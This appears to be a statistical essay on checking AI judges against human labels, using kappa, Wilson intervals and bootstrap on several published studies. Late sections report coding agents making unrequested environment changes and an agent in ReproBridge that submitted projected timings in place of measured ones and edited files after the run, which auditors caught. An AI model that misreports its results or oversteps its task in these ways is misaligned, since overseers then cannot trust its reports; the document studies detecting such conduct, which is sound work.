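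Nobody can list every flaw that a reviewer might raise, so the researchers could not measure FLINT's recall over all flaws. Instead they collected 21 pairs of patches, in which the first introduced a bug and the second fixed it. FLINT reviews the first patch, and the judge compares each reported issue with the second patch on the four criteria described earlier. A "yes" scores the judge's stated confidence divided by 100, and a "no" scores 0. FLINT's score is the average over criteria and issues. The researchers also average three runs of the judge, which reduces random errors but does not correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

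An example in *Learning From Developers* shows how subtle the decisions can be. Each processor core has its own buffer for compressing memory, with its own lock. The faulty patch found the current core's buffer and then took its lock, but a task could move to another core between the two steps. FLINT reported that the task would then use the wrong lock and corrupt data. The developers' fix dealt with a core being switched off between the two steps, which frees the buffer while the task is still using it. The judge decided that the root causes matched, with a confidence of 95. A strict reviewer could disagree, because the two accounts describe different failures, even though both occur between the same two steps.

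### The 80 judgements

The researchers sampled ten "yes" and ten "no" verdicts for each criterion, for a total of 80 per judge. Their phrase "we conduct a manual review" suggests that they did the labelling themselves. They do not say how many reviewers there were or what experience they had with the kernel, and they report no agreement between reviewers. They also do not say whether reviewers could see the judge's verdict or which system had reported the issue. The judge writes a reason for each answer, and a reviewer who read a fluent argument for "yes" before deciding would be more likely to agree with it.

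The confusion matrices can be rebuilt from the published figures, with "yes" as the positive class. Pro had two false positives and one false negative. It answered "yes" 40 times and "no" 40 times, so it had 38 true positives and 39 true negatives. For Flash's high-confidence verdicts, the published figures are the total, 41, and the ratios. A recall of 1.00 means there were no false negatives, and a precision of 0.75 means there were three true positives for each false positive. The only counts that also match the published specificity of 0.906 are 9 true positives, 3 false positives and 29 true negatives.

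| | Pro | Flash | Flash, confidence above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge yes, reviewer yes | 38 | 20 | 9 |
| Judge yes, reviewer no | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Judge no, reviewer yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge no, reviewer no | 39 | 39 | 29 |
| **Total** | 80 | 80 | 41 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Observed agreement | 96.3% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
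| Kappa | 0.925 | 0.475 | 0.809 |
| Published 95% interval for kappa | 0.842 to 1.000 | 0.282 to 0.668 | 0.601 to 1.000 |

### High recall with low precision

The reviewer accepted 21 of the matches in Flash's sample. Flash marked 20 of these "yes", so its recall is 0.95, but it also marked "yes" on 20 that the reviewer rejected, so its precision is 0.50. Of its 40 "no" labels, 39 were correct. A low threshold produces this pattern because a judge that accepts any rough resemblance misses few real matches but lets in many false ones, each of which raises the score of the system under test. The researchers also conclude that Flash applied a "significantly more relaxed threshold" than Pro.

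The comparison between Flash and Pro is less reliable because the two models judged different material. Pro judged issues that FLINT reported when running on Pro, while Flash judged issues that FLINT reported when running on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model whose reports probably match the real fix less often. A lower share of real matches can reduce precision by itself, as it did for the invented verifier. Suppose that only 48 of 1,000 comparisons are real matches. A judge with Pro's recall and specificity would accept about 47 of them and about 46 of the other 952, so its precision would also be about 0.50.

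Flash's specificity of 0.66 doesn't show whether it is more lenient than Pro, because the researchers fixed the share of "yes" verdicts in the sample at half. If Flash says "yes" to only 10% of comparisons in use, and its "yes" and "no" verdicts are each wrong as often as in the sample, it wrongly accepts 50 in 1,000 and correctly rejects about 878. Its specificity is then 0.95, the same as Pro's in the table. The researchers do not report how often Flash says "yes". Having both models judge the same issues would have shown whether Flash is more lenient.

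On a measure that counts only the best issue in each run, FLINT scored 0.75 with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, and 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash judged the Qwen runs and Pro judged the Gemini runs, so the open model's higher score may come from the difference in judges.

### Calculating the sampling error

The usual interval for a proportion adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed share. This fails near 0 and 1. If a judge is right nine times out of nine, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true share, and it keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed share. For a share p of n items, with z = 1.96, this works out as

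centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Pro agreed with the reviewer on 77 of 80 judgements, so p is 0.9625 and z²/n is 0.048. The centre is (0.9625 + 0.024) / 1.048 = 0.941 and the half-width is 0.046. The interval for observed agreement is therefore 89.5% to 98.7%.

For kappa, the rough standard error used earlier for the invented verifier fits the worked example that McHugh gives in a guide to kappa for medical researchers, which FLINT's researchers cite. For Pro, with a chance agreement of 0.5,

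standard error = √(0.9625 × 0.0375 / 80) / 0.5 = 0.042

and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.925 gives 0.842 to 1.008. The published interval is the same except that it stops at 1.000. The same formula reproduces the other two published intervals. *Wonders of Biostatistics* (2012) sets out the fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, which also allows for sampling error in the chance agreement. It leaves Pro's interval unchanged and narrows Flash's slightly, to between 0.31 and 0.64.

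A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for kappa without a formula for the standard error. The researcher draws 80 judgements at random from the original 80, with repeats allowed, and calculates kappa on the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This percentile method works for any statistic calculated from labels and predictions. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the full procedure.

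The bootstrap does not work well on small samples because a resample can only contain judgements that were in the original. Flash's high-confidence verdicts include no false negatives, so every resample has a recall of 1.00 and the bootstrap interval has no width, although the recall comes from only nine cases. The Wilson interval for nine out of nine is 0.70 to 1.00.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval were too narrow. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for proportions. For F1, they add one to each cell of the confusion matrix and draw random sets of cell shares consistent with the counts. This method can also be used for kappa. Arawjo (2026), in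 *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

### What 80 or 41 judgements can settle

Pro's published interval extends to 1.000, but its kappa can't be 1, because the judge and the reviewer disagreed three times. A bootstrap interval would also extend to 1. About 4.7% of resamples would contain none of the three disagreements, so the top 2.5% would all have a kappa of 1. The Wilson limits for observed agreement, 89.5% and 98.7%, give a better interval. In a sample balanced by verdict, kappa is twice the observed agreement, minus one, so the limits for kappa are 0.79 and 0.97. The lower limit is now just inside Landis and Koch's "substantial" band, so the sample does not quite establish that Pro's agreement is "almost perfect".

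The intervals for Pro and for all of Flash's verdicts are far apart under any of these methods. So 80 judgements each are enough to show that Pro's verdicts agreed with its reviewer's more closely than Flash's did with its own reviewer's, on the issues each one judged. But Flash's interval covers parts of the "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" bands, so 80 judgements are too few to place it in one of them. McHugh's guide advises placing little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60, and Flash's kappa could be above or below that threshold.

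Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. By the simple formula, estimating kappa to within 0.05 either way would take about 220 judgements at Pro's level of agreement and about 1,200 at Flash's.

These calculations assume that the 80 judgements are independent. If they come from the 21 pairs of patches, there are about four per pair, and a judge that misreads one fix may get several criteria wrong. If the errors within a pair had a correlation of 0.3, the 80 judgements would carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow.

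FLINT's false-report rate is also based on a small sample. The researchers manually checked 20 issues from the full system and 20 from a version without its rules and source code. They judged 13 of the first group and 9 of the second to be real, so the false-report rates were 35% and 55%. Combining the two Wilson intervals puts the improvement between −10 and +46 percentage points. That range includes zero, so the sample is too small to show that the rules and source code reduce false reports.

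### A confidence cut-off chosen afterwards

Flash's kappa of 0.809 covers only the 41 of the 80 judgements on which its stated confidence was above 90. The researchers applied this filter after comparing Flash's confidence on the same 80 judgements, which averaged 92.63 when its verdict was right and 80.24 when it was wrong. They concluded that Flash can "perform close to human" with the filter.

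A cut-off chosen this way partly fits chance features of the sample. If a few wrong verdicts happen to have a confidence of 88, a cut-off of 90 removes them and raises the kappa, but in the next sample the wrong verdicts may have a confidence of 93. The published interval does not account for this effect, because it was calculated as if the cut-off had been fixed in advance. Arawjo advises tuning a judge on data entirely separate from the labelled items used to assess it, and counts even informal adjustments made after looking at disagreements as cheating. The researchers could have chosen the cut-off on these 80 judgements and then tested it on a newly labelled sample.

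Subtracting the high-confidence table from the full one shows what the filter removed:

| | Confidence above 90 | Confidence of 90 or below |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" verdicts that were right | 9 of 12 | 11 of 28 |
| "No" verdicts that were right | 29 of 29 | 10 of 11 |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.21 |

The checker's confidence seems somewhat related to whether its "yes" is right. But if the two were unrelated, at least nine of the 12 confident "yes" verdicts would still be right by chance about 4% of the time. That would be modest evidence for a cut-off fixed beforehand, and it is weaker for one chosen after seeing the results. The Wilson interval for the precision of 9 out of 12 is 0.47 to 0.91, so a confident "yes" could be wrong about half the time. McHugh advises at least 30 comparisons and Arawjo at least 30 human labels. The 41 verdicts satisfy both rules, but recall is calculated from only nine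 of them.

The filter also drops 39 of the 80 judgements, including 12 of the 21 matches that the reviewer accepted. If these cases stay in FLINT's score and an unconfident "yes" counts as a "no", the table for all 80 judgements becomes 9 true positives, 3 false positives, 12 false negatives and 56 true negatives. Observed agreement rises from 74% to 81%, but recall falls from 0.95 to 0.43 and kappa falls from 0.475 to 0.44. Used this way, the filter corrects the judge's tendency to accept too much, but the judge then misses more than half of the matches. The higher kappa from filtering applies only if someone else decides the unconfident cases or the score excludes them.

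Even if the kappa of 0.81 were well established, it would not make the judge safe for comparing systems. Arawjo simulated tests between equally good systems, using AI judges whose errors favoured one of them. In one case, the judge had a kappa of 0.81, and the test found a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. He recommends using the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct the comparison, however high the kappa is.

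### Fifty findings from a security audit

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, used an AI judge for nearly the same task and described their check of it more fully. They ran five tools that look for security flaws, including their own, Creed, on 50 functions, each with a known vulnerability. The tools reported 912 findings, and the judge decided whether each one matched the vulnerability's public description and fix. Because a model may favour text from its own family and the tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers chose a judge from another company, GPT-5.4. FLINT had no such protection when Pro judged reports it had written itself.

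Two doctoral students in security independently labelled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The researchers do not say whether the students knew which tool had produced each finding. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48, or 96%. In both disagreements, the judge rejected a match that the students had accepted.

For 48 out of 50, z²/n is 0.077, the centre of the Wilson interval is 0.927 and the half-width is 0.062, so the interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. The usual interval would run from 90.6%, which is too optimistic a lower limit, to 101.4%, which is impossible because a proportion can't exceed 100%.

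Observed agreement also depends on how many findings were real matches, which the researchers do not report for the sample. Across the five tools, the judge accepted at least one finding in 122 of the 250 combinations of tool and function. If it accepted about one finding in each of those 122, a random sample of 50 findings would contain about seven accepted ones. Adding the two matches the judge missed gives nine real matches. Most of the 96% agreement would then come from findings that clearly did not match, and a judge that rejected everything would still agree with the students on 41 of 50, or 82%. Under these assumptions, the judge's kappa is 0.85 and its recall is 7 out of 9, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.94.

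Seven accepted findings are also too few to estimate the rate of false acceptances precisely. Even if none of the seven were wrong, the Wilson interval would reach 35%. Liu and Böhme checked every finding that the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one false acceptance among at least 122, or less than 1%. Because they checked all of them, this figure has no sampling error for these tools and functions. It can still contain human error, and the check was not blinded, since whoever did it knew that the judge had accepted every finding.

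The full check covers only one kind of error. The judge rejected nearly 800 findings, and the evidence about those still comes from the random sample, in which two of about 43 rejections were wrong. The corresponding interval for the error rate is roughly 1% to 15%, or about 10 to 120 missed matches among all rejections. A missed match lowers a tool's measured recall if no other finding explains the same flaw. Liu and Böhme inspected the 11 flaws that Creed had apparently missed and found that the judge was wrong about two of them, so Creed had explained 41 of the 50 flaws, not the 39 in its published score. They don't describe a similar inspection for the other tools, so Creed's lead over its strongest rival could be larger or smaller than the published five flaws.

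## Refactorings, agent misbehaviour and documentation: high agreement with low kappa

Kappa is observed agreement on another scale when the two verdicts are equally common in a sample, but in a lopsided sample agreement can be high while kappa is low. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI judge agreed with human labels on 77.7% of refactored code examples, yet kappa was 0.047. Some researchers take results like this as a sign that kappa misleads when one class is rare, and others as a sign that the judge is poor. Each explanation is right in some cases. The judge of refactored code was poor, but in a study of software documentation, kappa fell although the judge probably hadn't become worse.

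### The two paradoxes of kappa

The invented verifier in the first section agreed with the expert on 85 of 100 designs and had a kappa of 0.69. Suppose that 30 of the designs that both had failed are replaced by 30 that both pass. There are still 10 false accepts and 5 false rejects, so agreement is still 85%. But the verifier now passes 90 designs and the expert 85, which gives

chance agreement = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

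kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. It arises when both raters give most items the same label, because chance agreement is then high and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for raters of fixed accuracy and finds that the effect becomes visible once the common class exceeds about 60% of items.

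The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters' pass rates differ more. Suppose that two pairs of raters each agree on 60 of 100 items. In one pair, the raters pass 60 and 70 items, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they pass 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair has the higher kappa because its raters would agree less often by chance. A verifier that is far too strict can therefore have a higher kappa than one with roughly the right pass rate and the same observed agreement.

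### AI judges of refactored code

Refactoring improves the structure of code without changing what it does. Martin Fowler's standard catalogue describes 61 types, such as giving a variable a clearer name or moving part of a long function into a new one. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, refactor Fowler's own examples. Some prompts gave only the name of the refactoring, some added step-by-step instructions or a formal rule, and some asked for better code without naming any refactoring. Each model produced 229 results.

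Two researchers independently labelled every result a success or a failure by comparing it with Fowler's solution. Their kappa was 0.864 for GPT-4o-mini's results and 0.774 for DeepSeek's, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Each model then judged the other's results. It received the name of the refactoring and the code before and after, but not Fowler's solution, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure.

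The counts below are consistent with the published figures. Each set is named after the percentage of its results that the researchers accepted, which was 80% for one and 58% for the other.

| | 80% set | 58% set |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and researchers accept | 174 | 128 |
| Only the judge accepts | 41 | 62 |
| Only the researchers accept | 10 | 5 |
| Judge and researchers reject | 4 | 34 |
| **Total** | 229 | 229 |
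| Observed agreement | 77.7% | 70.7% |
| Chance agreement | 76.6% | 55.3% |
| Kappa | 0.047 | 0.345 |
| Positive agreement | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Negative agreement | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The paper attributes the 80% set to GPT-4o-mini, but it probably swaps the two models' names. Its success rates imply that the researchers accepted 133 of GPT-4o-mini's results and 184 of DeepSeek's 229, which is 80%. For the other set, the paper reports that the judge accepted 70% and the researchers 50%. Those shares would give a kappa of 0.415, not the published 0.345, which matches shares of 83% and 58%.

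Positive and negative agreement measure how well two raters agree on each class separately. If both raters accept a items, both reject d, and they disagree on b + c, then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive and negative agreement are the F1 scores with "pass" and "fail", respectively, as the positive class. In the 80% set, negative agreement is 8 / (8 + 51), or 0.14. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a similar example, in which examiners had 94% agreement on "breeding yes" but only 22% on "breeding no".

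Both judges accepted many results that the researchers had rejected, 41 of 45 in the 80% set and 62 of 96 in the 58% set. If the 80% set is DeepSeek's, 39 of the 45 rejected results came from prompts that did not name a refactoring. Much of that code may have been reasonable but changed in a different way from Fowler's solution. A judge that mainly checked whether the new code looked sound would accept it, while the researchers were checking whether the model had applied the intended refactoring.

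### Adjusting kappa for prevalence and bias

In 1993 Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa mentioned earlier. It replaces the two agreement counts with their average and the two disagreement counts with theirs. In the 80% set, 174 and 4 both become 89, while 41 and 10 both become 25.5. Each rater now accepts exactly half the items, so, as in a verdict-balanced sample,

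adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.777 − 1 = 0.555

Two indices show how much the adjustment changes the result. The prevalence index is the difference between the two agreement counts divided by the total, (a − d) / n. The bias index is the difference between the two disagreement counts divided by the total, (b − c) / n. Writing P and B for these indices,

kappa = (adjusted kappa − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

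For the 80% set, P is 0.74 and B is 0.14, and adjusting for them converts 0.555 back to 0.047. Kappa falls as P grows, which produces the paradox of high agreement with low kappa, and rises as B grows, which produces the paradox that kappa can be higher when the raters' pass rates differ.

The prevalence index depends on the judge's leniency as well as on how common good refactorings are, because it equals the judge's acceptance rate plus the researchers' acceptance rate, minus one. If the judge had accepted 80% of the results, as the researchers did, the index would have been 0.61. The judge's leniency raised it to 0.74, so adjusting for prevalence also removes part of the effect of that leniency.

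### Is the rare class or the judge to blame?

Cohen's kappa changes with the mix of items even when a verifier's error rates do not, which is the main argument against it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for this reason, because its validation sets are imbalanced by design, and reports raw agreement, adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1 instead. Collot and colleagues object more broadly to using kappa to choose between AI judges. They argue that agreement measures test whether two raters are consistent, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

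Kappa is useful because agreement on a common class is easy to achieve. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of questions with human preferences between chatbots' answers. For every judge, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper claims they raise it. Gemini's results imply a chance agreement of 0.69, which requires uneven use of the labels. With two evenly used labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

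The refactoring figures suggest that the rarity of bad results did not lower kappa. In the 80% set, the judge accepted 174 of the 184 results that the researchers had accepted (94.6%) and 41 of the 45 they had rejected (91.1%). If the researchers had accepted half the results and the judge had kept these acceptance rates, kappa would have been 0.946 − 0.911, or about 0.03, so balancing the set would not have helped this judge. The judge of the 58% set accepted 96.2% of good results and 64.6% of bad ones. With those rates on the 80% set, where bad results are rarer, its kappa would have been 0.39, slightly higher than the 0.345 it had on its own set.

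Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues call the kappas "artificially low" and attribute them to the imbalance. The calculation above and the human labels both contradict this for the 80% set. The two researchers who labelled the same imbalanced results had a kappa of at least 0.774 with each other before they discussed their disagreements, so people could tell good refactorings from bad ones in this set even though the judge could not.

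The low kappa in the 80% set also rests on enough cases of the rare class to show what the judge can do. The researchers rejected 45 results in that set, and the judge rejected only 4 of those. The Wilson interval for that share is 4% to 21%, so the judge would probably miss most bad refactorings in a larger sample too. The interval for kappa, using the fuller formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, is −0.07 to 0.17, compared with 0.24 to 0.45 for the 58% set. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because each example appears up to four times with different prompts.

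The adjusted kappa of 0.555 doesn't reflect any of this. A judge that accepted every result in the 80% set would agree with the researchers 80.3% of the time and have an adjusted kappa of 0.607, higher than the real judge's, but its ordinary kappa would be 0. Adjusted kappa also ranks the two sets in the wrong order, with 0.555 for the judge that rejected 9% of the bad results and 0.415 for the one that rejected 35%.

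| | 80% set | 58% set | Accepting everything in the 80% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 77.7% | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.555 | 0.415 | 0.607 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.047 | 0.345 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.06 | 0.42 | undefined |

Kilem Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) as a more stable alternative to kappa. It sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. Chance agreement therefore falls as the labels become more lopsided, whereas in kappa it rises. As a result, AC1 overstates the performance of the judge of the 80% set even more than adjusted kappa does. The Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes or no labels, leads to the same conclusion as kappa. So does balanced accuracy,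 the average of recall and specificity, which Collot and colleagues prefer. Balanced accuracy is 0.52 for the 80% set and 0.66 for the 58% set, where 0.50 means no ability to tell the classes apart.

*Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how consistently people rate streets from online images, recommends reporting both kappa and adjusted kappa, because the adjusted version ignores differences in prevalence and assumes there is no bias. Adjusted kappa alone leaves out information that readers need. In one validation set in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 comparisons. With two possible labels, adjusted kappa is 0.96 however often each label was used. Ordinary kappa could also be 0.96 if the labels were evenly split, but it would be 0 if one annotator had given the same label all 50 times.

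### Rare violations by coding agents

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, studied coding agents that do things nobody asked for while working on a task, such as changing unrelated files. Ordinary programs detect most of these violations. For four checks, an AI judge reads the log of the agent's actions instead:

- **File Read:** the agent did not read the files it needed, or read others.
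- **Instruction Following:** it did not do the task.
- **Environment Integrity:** it made unnecessary changes to its working environment, such as installing packages.
- **Resource Exhaustion:** it wasted computing resources, for example by repeating a command that kept failing.

Three annotators with experience in AI research labelled 200 randomly chosen runs on each check, and the majority decided the final label. Do and colleagues don't say whether the annotators could see the judges' verdicts. Each cell below gives a judge's observed agreement with these labels, followed by kappa:

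| | File Read | Instruction Following | Environment Integrity | Resource Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute most of the negative kappas to the prevalence paradox, because agents seldom damage their environment or waste resources while writing a function. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with very long logs.

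Rarity can't explain the File Read results, because all three judges labelled the same 200 runs. The agreement figures and kappas are consistent with each other only if the annotators put 29 runs in the smaller class. Gemini identified 23 or 24 of those, Claude two and DeepSeek none. A judge that gave every run the more common label would have agreed with the annotators 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than Claude or DeepSeek did. Kappa separates Gemini from the other two far more clearly than raw agreement does. It also separates Gemini from Claude more clearly in the averages over all four checks, where their agreement is nearly equal (88.6% and 87.4%) but their kappas are 0.30 and −0.02.

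The Environment Integrity figures fit only if the annotators found a single violation in 200 runs and all three judges missed it. Kappa then depends almost entirely on the verdict for that run. A judge with one false alarm has 99.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.66 if it catches the violation, but 99.0% agreement and a kappa just below 0 if it misses it. When one verdict can change kappa this much, a kappa near zero is weak evidence against a judge. The Resource Exhaustion sample is little better, with three violations. Gemini and Claude caught none, while DeepSeek caught two but wrongly flagged 103 other runs.

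Kappa also hides a large difference between the judges on Environment Integrity. It is −0.01 for all three, although Claude raised three false alarms, Gemini 14 and DeepSeek 51. All three missed the only violation, and in that case kappa stays close to zero however many false alarms a judge raises. Raw agreement falls as false alarms increase, from 98.0% for Claude to 92.5% for Gemini and 74.0% for DeepSeek, so it provides information that kappa doesn't when violations are rare.

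Do and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge for the whole benchmark. In the sample, the annotators found no violation in any of the 14 runs that Gemini flagged for Environment Integrity. The benchmark's violation rates for this check, which reach 53% for one agent when it runs and tests code, may therefore include many false alarms. Precision and recall on a rare class measure this problem more directly than kappa does.

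### Documentation defects that became rarer

When a company replaces an old system, developers often write a specification of what the old code does and build the new system from that. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) checks such specifications with questions whose reference answers come from the code. One model answers each question from the specification alone, and a separate call to a model compares its answer with the reference. A mismatch counts as a defect, which may be a contradiction or a gap in the specification. Another model then revises the specification to fix the defects. On CardDemo, a public credit-card application, seven rounds of revision raised the share of matching answers from 59% to 89% on 911 questions that the revising model never saw.

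An expert checked the judge's verdicts on 120 of these questions, for both the initial and the final specification. Agreement on whether there was a defect rose from 87.5% to 92.5%, while kappa fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each pair of figures:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

initial specification: (0.875 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.50

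final specification: (0.925 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.75

The counts for the final specification confirm the second value:

| Final specification | Expert finds no defect | Expert finds a defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge finds no defect** | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| **Judge finds a defect** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | 105 | 15 | 120 |

For the final specification, the judge found no defect in 100 of the 120 cases and the expert in 105, so chance agreement is 0.833 × 0.875 + 0.167 × 0.125 = 0.75. Observed agreement rose by 5 percentage points from the initial specification to the final one, but chance agreement rose by 25. The maximum possible agreement beyond chance was 0.50 for the initial specification, and the judge and the expert achieved three quarters of it. For the final specification the maximum was 0.25, so each disagreement lowered kappa twice as much.

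In this study, the rarity of defects explains the fall in kappa from 0.75 to 0.70. If the expert found defects in half of the initial cases, which fits a chance agreement of 0.50, then the initial kappa equals Youden's index, at 0.75. For the final specification, Youden's index is 13/15 + 98/105 − 1, or 0.80. The judge was therefore at least as good at telling defects from non-defects at the end, although 15 defects are too few to show that it had improved. If its error rate had stayed at 12.5% on both classes, its final kappa would have been only 0.57. A reader who compared only the two kappas would conclude that the judge had become slightly worse, which is probably wrong. A sample with equal numbers of each verdict for both specifications would have kept chance agreement at 0.50.

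For the final specification, agreement is 0.96 on cases without a defect and 0.74 on defects. For the initial one, the published figures imply roughly 0.85 to 0.89 on both. So agreement on defects fell while overall agreement rose. Agreement on a class also falls when the class becomes rarer and false alarms make up more of what the judge flags, so the drop doesn't show that the judge missed more defects. Adjusted kappa rises from 0.75 to 0.85. It suits this case better than it suited the refactorings, but it doesn't measure agreement on each class separately.

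Whether kappa rises or falls also depends on the number of labels. When Erata and colleagues treated contradictions and gaps as separate labels, kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.65. In 12 of the 27 disagreements about the initial specification, the judge and the expert both reported a defect but labelled it differently, which the two-label comparison counts as agreement.

All of these figures may be too high, because the expert was not blinded. The expert saw the judge's verdicts and AI-written draft assessments, and changed 25 of the 120 drafts for the initial specification and 7 for the final one. Any influence the drafts had on the expert may have differed between the two specifications.

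Calculating chance agreement can also rule out the paradox. In a later check, five specialists judged whether 24 defects the system had reported were genuine. On the 18 that all five could decide, pairs of specialists agreed 61.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.13. This implies a chance agreement of about 0.55, close to the minimum of 0.50, so lopsided labels contributed little to the low kappa. For reported defects about data and records, 34 of the specialists' 35 votes were "genuine". For those about screens and navigation, the votes split 24 to 24 with two abstentions, because the specialists disagreed about how much of the old interface the new system had to preserve.

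## An audit of reproduction runs in which few results were invalid

Kappa can be high even when one class is rare. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rerun experiments from published machine-learning papers and a second AI system audit whether the reported results were genuine. Two people reviewed 818 of the outcomes and found only 39 invalid (4.8%), yet the better of two auditors had a kappa of 0.83 with them. Because the reviewers read every outcome from the papers they checked, including those the auditors had passed, their counts can be used to calculate what a verdict-balanced sample would have missed.

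### What the auditors check

The benchmark has 1,029 tasks from 36 papers accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each task asks an agent to reproduce one number from a paper's main tables. Five people had already run each experiment separately, and an agent's result counts as a match if it falls within an interval calculated from their scores. In each of three evaluations, four models attempted every task twice, once from the paper's original code and once from a "refined" version with repairs, setup scripts and a guide.

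A number that matches the published score is weak evidence by itself because the agent can read that score. The agent might copy it, measure something else, alter an input to the formula, choose what to report after seeing the values, or calculate the wrong statistic. In one case, the agent had to report how long a pass through the training data takes. The execution records show about 32.5, 53 and 92 seconds, but the agent's submitted results and local logs gave 206, 335 and 579 seconds, which it had projected from timings on part of the data. It had also edited files after the program finished. The measured times would have matched too, so only the execution records revealed the substitution.

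An auditor traces each reported value back through the output file, the log and the script. One AI session proposes violations, another tries to refute them, and a panel reviews contested cases. Findings that remain uncertain count as passes. The main auditor, Codex, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second, Claude, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the first evaluation, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 869 matching results from the original code, and Codex rejected 173 of them, which lowered the model's success rate from 84% to 68%.

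### High kappa with a rare class

The reviewers examined 409 tasks from eight randomly chosen papers, with one outcome from the original code and one from the refined version. With "invalid" as the positive class, the results were:

| | Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags, reviewers find invalid | 31 | 24 |
| Auditor flags, reviewers find valid | 4 | 4 |
| Auditor passes, reviewers find invalid | 8 | 15 |
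| Auditor passes, reviewers find valid | 775 | 775 |
| **Total** | 818 | 818 |
| Precision | 89% | 86% |
| Recall | 79% | 62% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Observed agreement | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Chance agreement | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.70 |

An auditor that flagged nothing would agree with the reviewers 95.2% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Codex could exceed chance agreement by at most 8.6 percentage points, and it exceeded it by 7.2.

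Writing kappa in terms of the four counts shows why it stays high. If a is the number of true positives, b false positives, c false negatives and d true negatives, then

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is much larger than the other three counts, this is close to 2a / (2a + b + c), which is the F1 score for the rare class. F1 is 0.84 for Codex and 0.72 for Claude, both within about 0.01 of kappa. So when a class is very rare, kappa depends mainly on the ratio of errors to correct detections. Codex made 12 errors and 31 correct detections. If it had wrongly flagged 39 valid outcomes instead of four, its specificity would still be 95%, but its kappa would be 0.54. Keeping kappa high therefore requires a lower false-positive rate when the class is rarer.

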